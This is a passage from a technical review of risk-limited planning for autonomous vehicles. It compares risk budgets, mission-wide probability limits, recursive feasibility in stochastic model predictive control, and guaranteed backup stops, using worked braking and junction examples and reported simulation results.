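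The main comparison allowed 300 seconds of computation before each run, far more than the fraction of a second a car has. ARCS also limits expected cost rather than probability. Ho and colleagues suggest that limits on probability would benefit from the same recursion, but they leave this to future work.

### Checking every belief in the search tree

*Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (Zhitnikov and Indelman, 2025) presents an online search that also applies its constraint throughout the plan. The search requires every belief along a sequence of future actions and observations to assign at least a given probability, say 99%, to being in a safe state, rather than carrying a budget.

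Their earlier formulation has a second setting, the share of future belief sequences that must pass this test. Suppose that at the junction every belief in a sequence must be at least 99% safe, and 95% of sequences must pass. The plan to go in either case would then be allowed, because only the 5% of sequences with dense traffic fail. It would still be allowed if the risk in dense traffic were 100% instead of 20%, since the formulation does not limit how unsafe the failing sequences can be. The 2025 version fixes this by requiring every sequence to pass.

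The algorithm builds a search tree by simulating one possible future at a time. After each action, it checks the predicted belief, samples an observation, updates the belief and checks again. If either belief is less than 99% safe, the algorithm deletes the action that led to it. The first check is useful because the predicted belief is an average over all the observations that could follow, including those the search has not sampled. If this average is less than 99% safe, at least one of those observations must lead to an unsafe belief.

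After deleting the action, the algorithm also subtracts the rewards earned in simulations that used it from the estimated values further up the tree. Otherwise the car could head for a junction because of the time it would save by forcing its way in, just as the rover headed for tunnel A.

Zhitnikov and Indelman note that Ho and colleagues had already solved the mismatch between present and future plans, but with a solver that handles only discrete problems. Zhitnikov and Indelman's search handles continuous states, actions and observations, and it can stop at any time with a tree that contains only actions it has found to be safe.

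Zhitnikov and Indelman compared this search with the penalty-adjusting method of Jamgochian and colleagues in a task where an agent must reach a target between a cliff and a pit while unsure of its own position. With few simulations per decision, the agent fell in 16 of 70 trials using the penalty method and in none using the new search. In another task, a robot vacuum cleaner had to avoid a dangerous area on the way to its goal. The penalty method kept the robot as far from the area as possible, and it never reached the goal. They explain that the penalty method had averaged the penalties of dangerous actions into the value of safe ones nearby.

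These two tests required every belief to be 100% safe, so they do not show how well the method controls a small permitted risk. Zero failures in 70 trials is also consistent with a failure rate of about 4%. The guarantee covers only the observations the search sampled. If a situation has a 5% probability, twenty samples would miss it 36% of the time.

Requiring every belief to be at least 99% safe makes successive plans consistent, but it does not limit the risk of the whole drive. If each of 20 successive beliefs is exactly 99% safe, given no earlier collision, the probability of at least one collision is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. Ho and colleagues' risk budget shrinks as the rover takes risks, whereas the 99% requirement stays the same however much risk the car has already taken.

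### Adding up the risk of a trip

Most planners in the previous sections limit risk over one horizon at a time, and newer ones still do. *Adaptive Risk-Certified Event-Triggered Replanning for Dynamic Navigation* (2026) derives an upper bound on the risk over one horizon, given the information available at that moment, by adding up bounds for every obstacle and time step. The next bound is computed afresh from new information.

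A ten-minute trip contains 120 horizons of 5 seconds. With a limit of 0.1% per plan, a car that followed each plan to its end would have a total crash risk of at most 12%. A car that actually reached this bound on every trip would crash, on average, after less than an hour and a half of driving.

If the car re-plans every 0.1 seconds, the limits of its 6,000 plans add up to 600%, which is as uninformative as the 240% for the earlier ten-minute drive. The real risk depends on how much of each plan's risk falls in the first step, the only one the car carries out, so a limit of 0.1% per plan is compatible with very different crash rates. If every plan used its full limit and spread the risk evenly over its steps, the first step would carry 0.002%, and 6,000 such steps would again give 12%. If the full 0.1% fell in the first step every time, the car would crash on 99.8% of trips. If the risk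 always fell in later steps and the car steered away in time, it would never crash.

In practice, reacting to new observations usually lowers the risk. *Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021), by a team at the company ISEE AI that is separate from the group behind the left-turn planner, measured the effect at a simulated T-junction where another vehicle was turning left. Under a 1% risk limit, a planner that followed its first plan to the end crashed in 7 of 1,000 runs (0.7%), while one that re-planned every second crashed in 1 (0.1%). These counts are small, but they fit the pedestrian tests by de Groot and colleagues, in which a robot with plans as risky as 22.6% never hit anyone.

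### How a renewed limit can double the risk

Re-planning can also raise the risk above the limit. Huang and colleagues give the example of a racetrack with two sharp bends. Taking the first bend at 100 mph has a 10% chance of a crash, as does taking the second at 90 mph. Both are safe at 70 mph. The driver wants to go as fast as possible with a total crash risk of at most 10%.

The first plan is to take the first bend at 100 mph and the second at 70, which uses the whole 10% risk limit at the first bend. If the car gets through, the planner applies the limit again and permits 90 mph at the second bend. The total risk is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 19%, although neither plan exceeded 10%.

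The excess grows with more bends. Suppose a trip has T steps and a total risk limit of α, and a planner that looks N steps ahead gives each plan its proportional share, αN/T. If every plan uses its entire share on the first step, the car takes that share T times, for a total risk of up to αN, which is N times the limit. For the ten-minute trip, a total limit of 12% with 6,000 steps and a horizon of 50 gives 0.1% per plan, and the worst case is the 600% calculated above.

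The 2019 planner's left turn did not have this problem because the car committed only once. A drive through a series of junctions and merges is more like the racetrack, since each manoeuvre is a new chance to save time by taking a risk.

### Keeping a risk account

Huang and colleagues address this by giving the planner a risk budget that it keeps throughout the trip. It starts at a fixed amount and can grow by a small allowance at every step, so a designer can set a limit per trip, per hour or a combination of the two. Before each action, the planner looks for a plan whose estimated risk fits within the budget. If it finds none, the vehicle makes an emergency stop and waits until the planner finds one that fits.

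Whenever the vehicle carries out a new action, the planner subtracts the probability g of a collision in the next step and the probability s of a collision during an emergency stop from there, which reduces the risk budget from ρ to ρ − g − s. From the next step onwards, either the planner finds a plan that fits the remaining budget or the vehicle brakes, and the planner has already subtracted the risk of braking. Working backwards from the end of the trip, the total risk is at most g + s + (ρ − g − s) = ρ, plus any allowance added along the way. On the racetrack, the first bend would use up the 10% budget, and the car would have to take the second at 70 mph.

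The proof assumes correct predictions and treats a stopped vehicle as safe. It also requires the planner to calculate g and s as if it will receive no further observations before braking. The planner can use more optimistic estimates for the rest of the plan without affecting the guarantee.

In the T-junction test, the limit was 1%, and the simulator drew the other vehicle's path from the same model that the planners used for prediction. A lower cost means the vehicle completed the manoeuvre more efficiently.

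| Planner | Collision rate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plans once | 0.7% | 24.68 |
| Re-plans with a renewed 1% limit | 0.1% | 24.18 |
| Re-plans, assuming the most likely future observations | 1.5% | 23.87 |
| Re-plans with a risk budget | 1.0% | 24.02 |

Only the planner that assumed the most likely observations had a collision rate above 1%. The risk-budget planner used its full allowance, which Huang and colleagues consider an advantage because it was less conservative. But it lowered the cost by less than 1% compared with the planner that used the renewed limit, and crashed ten times as often. The test contained only one risky event, so the risk allowed by the renewed limit could not add up as it does on the racetrack.

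The risk budget had a clearer advantage in a second test, which used three tractor-trailers and a risk limit of one in a million. Its cost was 9.6% lower than that of the renewed limit. Neither planner crashed in 1,000 runs, but confirming that a planner meets the limit would take about three million runs.

### Limits for a whole mission

A planner can require a minimum probability that the vehicle will stay safe until the end of its mission, instead of subtracting risks from an account. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, argue that this is more meaningful than a separate limit for every step. Guaranteeing a total risk of 0.1% over 6,000 steps through separate limits would mean keeping the risk at each step below about 0.000017%, which is close to forbidding any risk at all.

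It is difficult to decide what to require of a new plan made halfway through a mission. Suppose a mission must be 98% safe and its first half is free of risk. The vehicle then has an 80% chance of reaching a good position, from which the original plan is 99.5% safe, and a 20% chance of reaching a bad one, from which no plan is more than 92% safe. The average is 0.8 × 99.5% + 0.2 × 92% = 98%, as required.

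If the planner now applies the 98% requirement again, no plan from the bad position meets it. From the good position, the planner can choose a faster plan that is only 98% safe. Even if the vehicle keeps to the old plan from the bad position, the whole mission is then only 0.8 × 98% + 0.2 × 92% = 96.8% safe. The faster plan removes the extra safety in the good cases that the original plan needed to offset the bad ones.

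Wang and Gros prove that the remaining probability of safety stays constant on average as long as the vehicle follows its original plan. They therefore compare each new plan with the old one instead of with a fixed limit. From the current state, the new plan's probability of safety must be at least γ times that of the rest of the old plan, where γ is slightly below or equal to 1. The probability of completing the mission safely is then at least the first plan's probability multiplied by the γ from every re-planning step. The old plan always meets this requirement, so the vehicle always has a permitted plan.

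Wang and Gros tested this on a simple linear system with 11 steps. The first plan had to be 98% safe and each of the ten later factors was 0.99, which guarantees a mission success rate of at least 0.98 × 0.99¹⁰ = 88.63%. Of 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% succeeded. The failure rate was about a hundredth of what the guarantee allowed, which they attribute to their cautious sampling method.

For a car, the factors would have to be much closer to 1. Losing no more than 0.1% of safety over 6,000 plans would require a γ of about 0.99999983. Wang and Gros estimate the old plan's remaining safety by random simulation, and no practical number of simulations could measure differences that small. Their method also assumes that the vehicle observes its full state and always plans to the end of the mission.

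At the junction with dense traffic, the original plan was to force a way in with an 80% chance of safety. Wang and Gros's rule only requires a new plan to match the old one's chance of safety, so it would permit the car to go. Their approach makes plans consistent by allowing the 20% risk that the first plan included, whereas Ho and colleagues exclude that risk from the first plan. Both approaches can keep the overall risk at 1%, but only Ho and colleagues' approach also protects a passenger who meets dense traffic.

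Mission-wide limits suit tasks with a known end. *PRO-SPECT* (2026), a planner for a drone working with a ground vehicle, divides a mission into tours and re-plans a few at a time. It calculates the risk budget for those few from the success probabilities of the later tours, so the mission-wide limit still holds.

A car in daily use has no such end, and a fixed budget can run out. Gaussian predictions give every position near another vehicle some collision probability, so a car that has used up its budget might never be allowed to move off. Adding a steady allowance to the budget solves this, but the total permitted risk then grows with time. Huang and colleagues demonstrated their planner on a real truck among virtual vehicles, with a starting budget of 0.001% and an allowance of 0.0001% per step. If the truck received that allowance in each of its 20 planning cycles per second, the budget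 for ten minutes would come to 1.2%.

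## Keeping a permitted plan available at every re-planning step

A planner that applies a risk limit at every step can run out of permitted plans without having made a mistake. Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s towards a stationary vehicle and can brake at up to 6 m/s². It needs 10² / (2 × 6) = 8.33 m to stop. The error in its position has a standard deviation of 0.3 m, so a 1% limit on the collision probability adds 2.33 × 0.3 = 0.70 m, for a total of 9.03 m. At an estimated distance of 9.1 m, full braking meets the limit with 7 cm to spare.

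After braking for a tenth of a second, the car has slowed to 9.4 m/s. It should be 8.13 m away, but the new estimate is 7.93 m. Stopping now takes 7.36 m. Even if the new measurement has reduced the standard deviation to 0.28 m, the 1% limit on collision risk still requires a margin of 0.66 m, so the car needs 8.02 m. Full braking remains the best action, but its collision risk is 2.3%. No plan meets the limit, so a planner that returns only permitted plans returns nothing.

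### Why a larger reserve is not enough

If new estimates scatter around the predictions with a Gaussian error of standard deviation 0.1 m, a shortfall large enough to cause this failure (0.11 m) occurs about one time in seven. If the vehicle brakes earlier and keeps a reserve of three standard deviations, the failure occurs about once in 740 updates, or every 74 seconds at ten plans a second, and with five standard deviations about once in four days of continuous driving. But a Gaussian error has no upper bound, so any finite reserve eventually fails if every plan restarts from the newest estimate.

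*Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Discounted Probabilistic Constraints* (Yan, Goulart and Cannon, 2018) states that with unbounded disturbances, a planner cannot usually guarantee both recursive feasibility and constraint satisfaction at every instant. If disturbances are bounded, the planner can avoid this problem by preparing for the worst case, but doing so can require a lot of extra room. If each estimate could fall up to 0.2 m short of the last prediction, the car, which would make about 17 plans before it stopped, would need up to 3.4 m more.

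### A planner for traffic with several possible behaviours

Ren, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Chance-constrained Model Predictive Control under Gaussian Mixture Model Uncertainty*, look for conditions under which a car in traffic always keeps a permitted plan. They assume that the ego vehicle knows its own state exactly and that all the uncertainty lies in the other vehicles' movements. As in the planner of Zhou and colleagues, a Gaussian mixture describes each of those vehicles, with one component, or mode, for each behaviour. The constraint covers the whole manoeuvre:

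P(no collision with any of J vehicles at any of T steps) ≥ 1 − ε

In the tests, ε is 5%. Using Boole's inequality, the planner gives each vehicle at each step an equal share, ε/(TJ), which is 0.5% with one other vehicle and ten steps. The planner treats each other vehicle as a polygon and must keep the ego vehicle beyond at least one of the polygon's edges by Γ standard deviations, where Γ is the Gaussian quantile for the share, here 2.58. This margin applies in full to every mode, however unlikely, so the planner can't ignore an improbable turn as it could under the density rule of Zhou and colleagues.

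The planner switches between two kinds of horizon. When no other vehicle matters, it uses an ordinary receding horizon, and each plan must end in a terminal set, a set of states in which the car can remain indefinitely while staying on the road and within its speed limits. The rest of the old plan, followed by an action that keeps the car in the set, is therefore always a valid new plan. Ren and colleagues assume that such a set exists. The set is defined without considering other vehicles, so it does not give the car an escape route in the middle of a junction.

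During an interaction, such as a lane change or a turn, the planner uses a shrinking horizon. The end time stays fixed, so a ten-step plan is followed by a nine-step plan, then an eight-step one. Because no new step is added at the end, the planner only has to check whether the rest of the old plan still satisfies the constraint under the new predictions. The car should start the manoeuvre only if it has a permitted plan for all of it. Otherwise it stays in its lane.

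### What the safety theorem assumes

For the old plan to remain valid, the forbidden regions must not grow into it. Ren and colleagues ensure this with two assumptions. The number of modes never increases, and any shift in a predicted mean is at most Γ times the reduction in its spread. In one dimension, if the mean moves from μ to μ′ and the standard deviation falls from σ to σ′, then

μ′ + Γσ′ ≤ μ + Γ(σ − σ′) + Γσ′ = μ + Γσ

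The new boundary is therefore never further out than the old one. For example, if the standard deviation falls from 1 m to 0.8 m, the margin shrinks by 0.52 m and the mean may move by at most that much.

The safety theorem covers two planners. The nominal planner uses the constraint as described. If it finds a plan at every step, the trajectory the car drives satisfies the original 5% limit. The robust planner replaces each spread with a larger upper bound. Under the two assumptions, if a permitted plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step, and the driven trajectory again satisfies the limit.

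Each step of the manoeuvre has a share of the 5% limit, and the shares add up to at most 5%. A step keeps the same share in every plan, so re-planning doesn't renew the limit, unlike on the racetrack with two bends. The planner checks each step against the latest prediction before the car takes it.

The assumption about the mean is much stronger than it looks, because it excludes surprises like the one that left the braking car without a plan. Even perfectly calibrated Gaussian predictions would often violate it. When new information reduces the standard deviation from 1 m to 0.8 m, the variance of the shift in the mean equals the variance lost, so the shift has a standard deviation of √(1² − 0.8²) = 0.6 m. The shift would exceed the permitted 0.52 m in about 39% of updates, and in half of those the forbidden region would expand towards the planned path. Ren and colleagues suggest that better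 predictions could reduce the violations they observed. That may be true of violations caused by erratic jumps, but accurate predictions also have to change when new evidence arrives.

The theorem also requires the exact means and covariances of the mixture. If the planner estimates them from samples, it can widen the margins to allow for estimation error. The 5% limit then holds with probability at least 1 − 2TJβ, where β is a tolerance the designer chooses. For two vehicles (J = 2), eight steps (T = 8) and β = 0.1%, this probability is at least 96.8%. This version of the theorem applies only to the nominal planner, and only to runs in which that planner always finds a plan.

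### What happened with real predictions

Ren and colleagues first simulated a lane change in which a car in the next lane either yielded or accelerated. They generated predictions that satisfied their assumptions and ran each case ten times. The robust planner always had a plan, as the theorem requires, but so did the nominal one. The nominal planner also achieved a lower cost because it moved between the positions predicted for the two behaviours, while the robust planner slowed down and dropped behind both.

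They then used the CARLA simulator with Trajectron++, a neural network that predicts road users' paths. The ego vehicle crossed a T-junction with one other car and a star-shaped junction with two. A third planner, the contingency planner, used a trajectory tree like *RACP*'s, with only the first action shared. In all 100 trials at each junction, the ego vehicle had a permitted plan when the interaction began.

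| Planner | Junction | Trials with a plan at every step | Mean travel time | Longest solve, averaged over trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | T | 93% | 6.88 s | 3.05 s |
| Nominal | Star | 92% | 5.20 s | 4.65 s |
| Robust | T | 85% | 8.32 s | 2.89 s |
| Robust | Star | 0% | – | – |
| Contingency | T | 97% | 6.62 s | 14.1 s |
| Contingency | Star | 95% | 5.10 s | 6.84 s |

The robust planner, the only one with a proof of recursive feasibility, failed to find a permitted plan more often than the others. The real predictions violated the proof's assumption because the predicted mean for a turning car shifted a lot between steps and the spread sometimes grew. The robust planner's larger margins then made a plan harder to find. At the T-junction, its vehicle stopped completely until the other car had left.

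A planner that tried to solve the whole task once, at the start, never found a plan. In earlier work by the group, Trajectron++ predictions of a car's position four seconds ahead varied by up to 28 m. Re-planning clearly helped, because later predictions varied less. The contingency planner's small lead over the nominal planner could be due to chance. The contingency planner has no feasibility guarantee, because its trajectories separate after the first action and may leave no common action for the next step. When it failed, the car had usually manoeuvred aggressively early on.

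The nominal planner at some point found no permitted plan in 7% of T-junction trials, which is more than the 5% collision risk it was allowed. When this happens, the algorithm only reports that no plan exists, so the theorem does not cover what the car does next. Ren and colleagues report a collision rate of 0%, but only for trials in which a plan always existed. They also drew the test positions from the predicted mixture, so the result confirms that the margins are cautious for that mixture, but not that real cars behave as predicted.

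None of the planners was fast enough to produce a new plan every 0.5 seconds, as required. The longest solves took about 6 to 28 times that long. Ren and colleagues attribute the long solve times partly to the integer variables that select which edge of each polygon the car must stay beyond.

### Risk from the start and risk from now

Other remedies from control theory apply to linear systems with random disturbances. Most keep a plan available by changing which probability the limit applies to. In the braking example, the collision risk of full braking from 9.1 m is 0.53% when calculated before the next measurement and averaged over everything that measurement might show. After the short estimate, the risk is 2.3%. A 1% limit therefore still permits full braking if it applies to the risk calculated at the start, but not if it applies to the risk calculated from the current estimate.

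| Remedy | Probability it limits | Main price |
|---|---|---|
| Plan from the predicted state | Violation at each step, averaged from the start | Constraints ignore the newest measurement |
| Interpolate between prediction and measurement | Violation at each step, averaged from the start | Needs symmetric margins and single-peaked noise |
| Discount later violations | Discounted sum of violation probabilities from the start | Late violations count for little |
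| Match the old plan's safety | Violation at each step, averaged from the start | A favourable measurement tightens the limit |
| Restart from the newest estimate with a reserve | Violation at each step, given the current estimate | A plan exists only with high probability |

Apart from the discounted sum, these limits apply to each time step separately, so the risk of a whole trip can still add up.

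### Planning from the predicted state

*Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control using Indirect Feedback* (Hewing, Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) splits the true state x into a nominal state z, where the system would be without disturbances, and an error e. Each new plan starts from the nominal state that the last plan predicted, whatever the sensors measure. In the braking example, the planner would check its constraints from 8.13 m even though the estimate was 7.93 m.

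The measurement still affects the cost of the plan and a correction that steers the system back towards the nominal state. With a fixed correction gain K, the error follows

e(k+1) = (A + BK) e(k) + w(k)

where A and B describe the system's dynamics and w is the disturbance. Nothing in this equation depends on the planner's choices. A designer can therefore calculate in advance a set that contains the error with the required probability at each step, and tighten the constraints by the size of that set. The disturbances never enter the constraints on the nominal state, so the old plan, extended with a terminal controller, always remains available.

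Hewing and colleagues apply the limit to the risk calculated from the initial state. This has the same weakness as the two-tunnel plan, since a car that has been unlucky may continue with a risk well above the limit. They think applying the limit from the current state can be too conservative, and is often infeasible when disturbances are unbounded. Their method also works when disturbances are correlated over time, which the interpolation method below does not allow.

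A car already braking at its limit of 6 m/s² can't brake harder to correct for being closer than planned. If disturbances are unbounded, the method can generally limit only the probability of exceeding an actuator's range, so some runs may require harder braking than the car can produce.

### Using favourable measurements

Planning from the predicted state also prevents the constraints from taking account of good news. If the braking car's new estimate is 0.2 m longer than predicted, the planner still works with the shorter distance. Köhler and Zeilinger (2022), in *Recursively feasible stochastic predictive control using an interpolating initial state constraint*, let the optimiser choose a starting point between the two:

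z₀(k) = (1 − λ) z₁(k−1) + λ x(k), with λ between 0 and 1

Here z₁(k−1) is the previously predicted state and x(k) is the measured state. Setting λ = 0 starts the new plan from the predicted state, so a plan always exists. After a favourable measurement, the planner can set λ = 1 to start from the measured state and use the extra distance.

Choosing the starting point based on how favourable the measurement is could break the probability limit. Some earlier methods restart from the measurement when that gives a permitted plan, and otherwise keep the prediction. Their proofs typically treat the last restart as a fresh beginning, after which the limit holds. Köhler and Zeilinger explain that this fails because, if the last restart was at step 10, every measurement since has been too unfavourable to allow another. Those runs have had less favourable measurements than average, so the ordinary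 probabilities no longer describe them.

Their own proof avoids this by requiring single-peaked, symmetric noise and symmetric margins. Moving the nominal state towards the measurement shrinks the current error. With such noise, a smaller current error never makes a later error less likely to stay inside a symmetric set, so the closed-loop error is at least as likely to stay within its margin as the error predicted at the start.

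Symmetric margins require more room than one-sided ones. In the braking example, a symmetric 1% margin also counts errors that leave the car further away than estimated, so it has to be 0.77 m instead of 0.70 m. The car would have needed to start braking slightly before the 9.1 m mark. With one-sided margins, the interpolating method failed to meet its probability limit in a simulation. The single-peak requirement also excludes many traffic predictions, because a mixture of "yields" and "keeps going" can have two peaks.

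Köhler and Zeilinger compared the methods on a simple inventory-style problem with Gaussian noise. The input had to stay within its range at least 80.6% of the time. They simulated 10,000 runs of 40 steps and expressed each cost as a percentage of a fixed linear controller's cost.

| Starting point of each plan | Average cost | Constraint satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| Interpolated | 82.0% | 82.6% |
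| Either predicted or measured, whichever costs less | 82.3% | 82.7% |
| Always predicted | 83.0% | 82.7% |
| Measured whenever feasible | 153.0% | 93.5% |

The first three differ by only one percentage point, so the choice between them made little difference here. But restarting from the measurement at every opportunity led to a cost more than 50% higher than the fixed controller's, and satisfied the constraint more often than necessary.

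### A steering example

A car's steering response changes with its speed, which the previous two methods don't allow for. Knaup and Tsiotras (2024), in *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems*, account for such changes while still starting each plan from the state mean and covariance that the last plan predicted. Each plan must end with both inside terminal limits. The limits must be set so that, from any state distribution within them, some control policy keeps the next distribution within them too, for every speed and road curvature in the permitted range.

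They simulated a vehicle following a curved path at 1 to 20 m/s, with limits on its steering and on its distance from the path. When the terminal limits covered all these conditions, the planner had a permitted plan at every step in all 20 trials. It was left without one in six trials when the terminal limits were calculated for average conditions, and in three when there were no terminal limits. The difference between six and three may be due to chance, but terminal limits designed for the wrong speed clearly don't guarantee that a permitted plan will be available.

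Knaup and Tsiotras prove that the probability limit holds from the start of the drive. They also offer a version that restarts from the measured state whenever possible, with a limit that holds given the state at the last restart. Köhler and Zeilinger's objection is relevant to this version because the limit is valid as a forecast made at the restart but need not hold among the runs in which no later restart was possible.

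### Letting the limit change over time

Yan and colleagues restart every plan from the measured state but let the limit move. Their constraint applies to a discounted sum of violation probabilities:

Σₖ γᵏ · P(violation at step k) ≤ e

where γ is the discount factor and e is the total budget. After each measurement, the planner shifts the old plan forward, adjusts it for the latest disturbance and calculates the smallest budget that this plan would meet. That becomes the new budget, so a permitted plan always exists. The budget rises after bad luck and falls after good luck, and Yan and colleagues prove that the original constraint still holds from the start.

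Discounting makes this possible but weakens protection later in the drive. At γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second, a violation after one minute counts about 1/400 as much as an immediate one. The method also uses Chebyshev's inequality, which requires only the mean and variance of the disturbance but gives very large margins. For a 1% limit, the margin is ten standard deviations, or 3 m in the braking example instead of 0.70 m.

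Bartos, Didier and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees*, change the limit without discounting. Like Wang and Gros, they compare each new plan with the old one, but they compare each step separately and use a receding horizon. Given the latest disturbance, the new plan must be at least as likely as the old one to satisfy the constraint at every future step.

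After the short estimate in the braking example, full braking has a 2.3% risk, so the new limit is 2.3%. If the estimate had been 0.2 m longer than predicted, the old plan's risk would have fallen to 0.03%, and the new plan's risk could be no higher than that. As in Wang and Gros's missions, this extra safety has to offset the unlucky cases, so the planner can't use the extra distance to delay braking. The average risk over all possible measurements stays within the original limit.

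Bartos and colleagues developed this rule so that the planner could also choose its feedback corrections afresh in each plan, which improves performance. The proofs behind the earlier methods then no longer hold, because the error depends on the planner's choices and its distribution may no longer have a single peak. Beyond the planning horizon, a fixed controller takes over, and a terminal set ensures that it meets the limit at every later step. Bartos and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, checking a finite number of those steps is enough. The method still assumes that the planner can measure the state directly, and it cannot enforce hard limits on braking or steering.

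*Closed-loop analysis of linear stochastic MPC with risk-averse constraints* (Schießl, Ou and colleagues, 2026) returns to planning from the predicted state but replaces the probability limit with a risk measure that accounts for severity, such as conditional value-at-risk, the average outcome in the worst cases. If the average stopping position in the worst 1% of cases must be short of the obstacle, the braking car needs a margin of 0.80 m instead of 0.70 m. Schießl and colleagues prove recursive feasibility and show that the constraint holds in closed loop from the start, even for non-Gaussian disturbances. For mixtures with several modes, though, Ren and colleagues found in a small numerical comparison that this kind of constraint could be excessively conservative and slow to compute.

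### When the planner has only an estimate

These general methods assume that the planner can measure the full state. *Output Feedback Stochastic MPC with Hard Input Constraints* (Joa, Bujarbaruah and Borrelli, 2023) drops that assumption and keeps strict limits on the controls, which suits a car better. It uses a Kalman filter to estimate the state from noisy measurements. For a linear system with Gaussian noise, the filter's belief is a Gaussian whose spread does not depend on the planner's actions, so the model can't represent a car edging forward to see more.

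The planner tightens its constraints by two margins. The first covers the difference between the true and estimated states, so that if the estimate satisfies the tightened constraints, the true state satisfies the original ones with probability at least 1 − pₓ. The second covers the change in the estimate at the next measurement with probability at least 1 − p_f, so a planner that has a permitted plan now will also have one at the next step with at least that probability. In the braking example, covering 99.8% of updates would require a further margin of about 0.29 m for the next measurement, and more for later ones.

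This method limits the risk given the current estimate, unlike the methods that average from the start. The tradeoff is that the planner will occasionally have no permitted plan. The probability that it has one at every step, over T steps, is at least (1 − p_f)^(T−1).

Joa and colleagues tested the method on a simple system with a position and a velocity, using a sensor that measured only the position. They simulated 10,000 runs of 50 steps. A planner that treated the estimate as the true state failed in 72.8% of runs. An older stochastic planner, designed without strict input limits, failed in 17.3%. The new planner failed in 0.08%, below the theoretical maximum of 9.5%. Joa and colleagues put the improvement over the older planner at 2,000 times, but these figures give about 216. The new planner was also very cautious, violating the state constraint in 0.0004% of steps although the limit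 was 5%.

The maximum of 9.5% over 50 steps corresponds to a failure probability of about 0.2% per step. That is too high for a car that makes 6,000 plans in a ten-minute trip, because the bound would allow a failure on almost every trip. Keeping the probability of running out of plans below 1% per trip would require about 0.00017% per step. For a single Gaussian error, the reserve would have to grow from 2.9 to about 4.7 standard deviations. This increase is modest, but it is enough only if the Gaussian model is accurate for errors that occur less than twice in a million updates.

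## Stochastic plans backed by a guaranteed safe stop

A planner can tolerate occasional failures of its chance-constrained search if it always has a backup plan that does not depend on probabilities. *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with a Safety Guarantee for Automated Driving* (Brüdigam, Olbrich and colleagues, 2021) presents such a planner for highway driving. One optimisation searches for an efficient trajectory under a chance constraint. Another searches for a backup trajectory that avoids collisions for any movement the surrounding cars could make and ends in a state from which the ego vehicle can safely brake to a stop in its lane. The car carries out the first action of the efficient plan only if a backup will still exist afterwards.

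### The loop and its proof

Both optimisations look ahead ten steps of 0.2 seconds. The planner starts each cycle with a stored backup and proceeds as follows:

1. It searches for an efficient trajectory that meets the chance constraint.
2. If it finds one, it computes where the first action would take the car and searches for a backup from there. If this succeeds, the car carries out the action and the planner stores the new backup.
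3. If it finds no efficient trajectory, it searches for a backup from the car's current state. If this succeeds, the car carries out the first action of that backup and the planner stores the rest.
4. If the search for a backup fails in either case, the car carries out the next action of the stored backup.

The safety proof is by induction. The car starts with a safe backup. Suppose it still has one at some later step. If the planner finds a new backup in that cycle, the car has a safe one for the next step. If not, the car follows the old backup for one step, and the rest of that backup is still safe because the planner checked it against everything the other cars could do, including what they have just done. The car therefore has a safe backup at every step, which also makes the planner recursively feasible.

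This proof does not rely on the chance constraint. In this design, safety depends on the backup, and the risk limit affects how boldly the car drives. In the main simulation, the constraint allowed a 20% chance per step of entering the safety margin around another car, which does not necessarily mean a collision because the margin includes extra braking distance. When Brüdigam and colleagues lowered the permitted chance to 0.1%, the allowance for uncertainty grew from 1.8 to 3.7 standard deviations, but the objective value for the drive hardly changed.

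### What the other cars may do

The backup must avoid each car's reachable set, which contains every position the car could occupy at a given time. In the simulations, another car can brake at up to 9 m/s² and accelerate at up to 5 m/s², so a car travelling at 20 m/s will be between 22 m and 50 m further along the road after two seconds. The planner enlarges this range to allow for the size of both vehicles and a bounded measurement error. It also joins the sets of successive steps to cover the time between them.

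Traffic rules make the sets smaller. Brüdigam and colleagues assume that other cars stay on the road, never reverse and never hit the car directly in front of them. Each may change lanes once within the two seconds, but only if it is going at least 10 m/s and the gap is large enough. A car behind the ego vehicle must not run into it but may pull out and pass. The planner therefore replaces that car with three imaginary ones, one in each lane it could use.

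A full stop from the ego vehicle's target speed of 27 m/s would take three seconds, but the backup can end earlier, once the vehicle is pointing straight along its lane and is far enough behind the car in front that both could brake fully without colliding. This requires the ego vehicle to brake at least as hard as the car in front, which it may not be able to do if its tyres are worn.

The assumed sideways movement is surprisingly small. Under the published limit of 0.4 m/s² on sideways acceleration, a car driving straight ahead can move at most 0.8 m sideways in two seconds and needs at least 5.9 seconds to change into the next 3.5 m lane. A four-second lane change is quite ordinary, but the guarantee does not cover it because it requires at least 0.88 m/s², more than twice the limit. A higher limit would fix this but would also enlarge every reachable set.

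The proof also assumes that the planner's model of the ego vehicle is exact. The planner uses a linear approximation, while the simulated car follows nonlinear equations, so the assumption does not strictly hold even in simulation.

### What the simulations showed

Brüdigam and colleagues simulated a three-lane highway with five other cars. In the regular scenario, all five kept their speed and lane. In the emergency scenario, a car in the left lane braked to a halt after four seconds, and a faster car behind it swerved into the centre lane just as the ego vehicle was about to move there.

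| Scenario | Planner | What the car did | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Efficient plan with backup | Overtook two slower cars | 11.32 |
| Regular | Backup planner alone | Stayed in its lane | 40,300 |
| Emergency | Chance-constrained planner alone | Collided | – |
| Emergency | Efficient plan with backup | Gave way, then overtook | 33,400 |
| Emergency | Backup planner alone | Never overtook | 42,800 |

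The difference in the regular scenario is less dramatic than it looks, because the cost depends mainly on how far the car's speed is from 27 m/s. If the planner squares that difference, as is usual, a car stuck at 20 m/s adds 490 to the cost at every step, so about 16 seconds behind a slower car would explain the whole gap. In the emergency scenario, the combined planner's cost was 22% lower than the backup planner's.

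In the emergency, the chance-constrained planner alone kept moving the car into the centre lane because it assigned a low probability to the other car's swerve. A second after the emergency began, it had no permitted plan left, and its car crashed. The combined planner also ran out of efficient plans, but its car followed backup trajectories for one second, slowed down and returned to the right lane. Two seconds after first running out of efficient plans, the combined planner tried to overtake again, found no backup for the manoeuvre and used the stored backup. Brüdigam and colleagues do not mention any fallback for the chance-constrained planner, so the test does not show whether simple emergency braking would also have prevented the crash.

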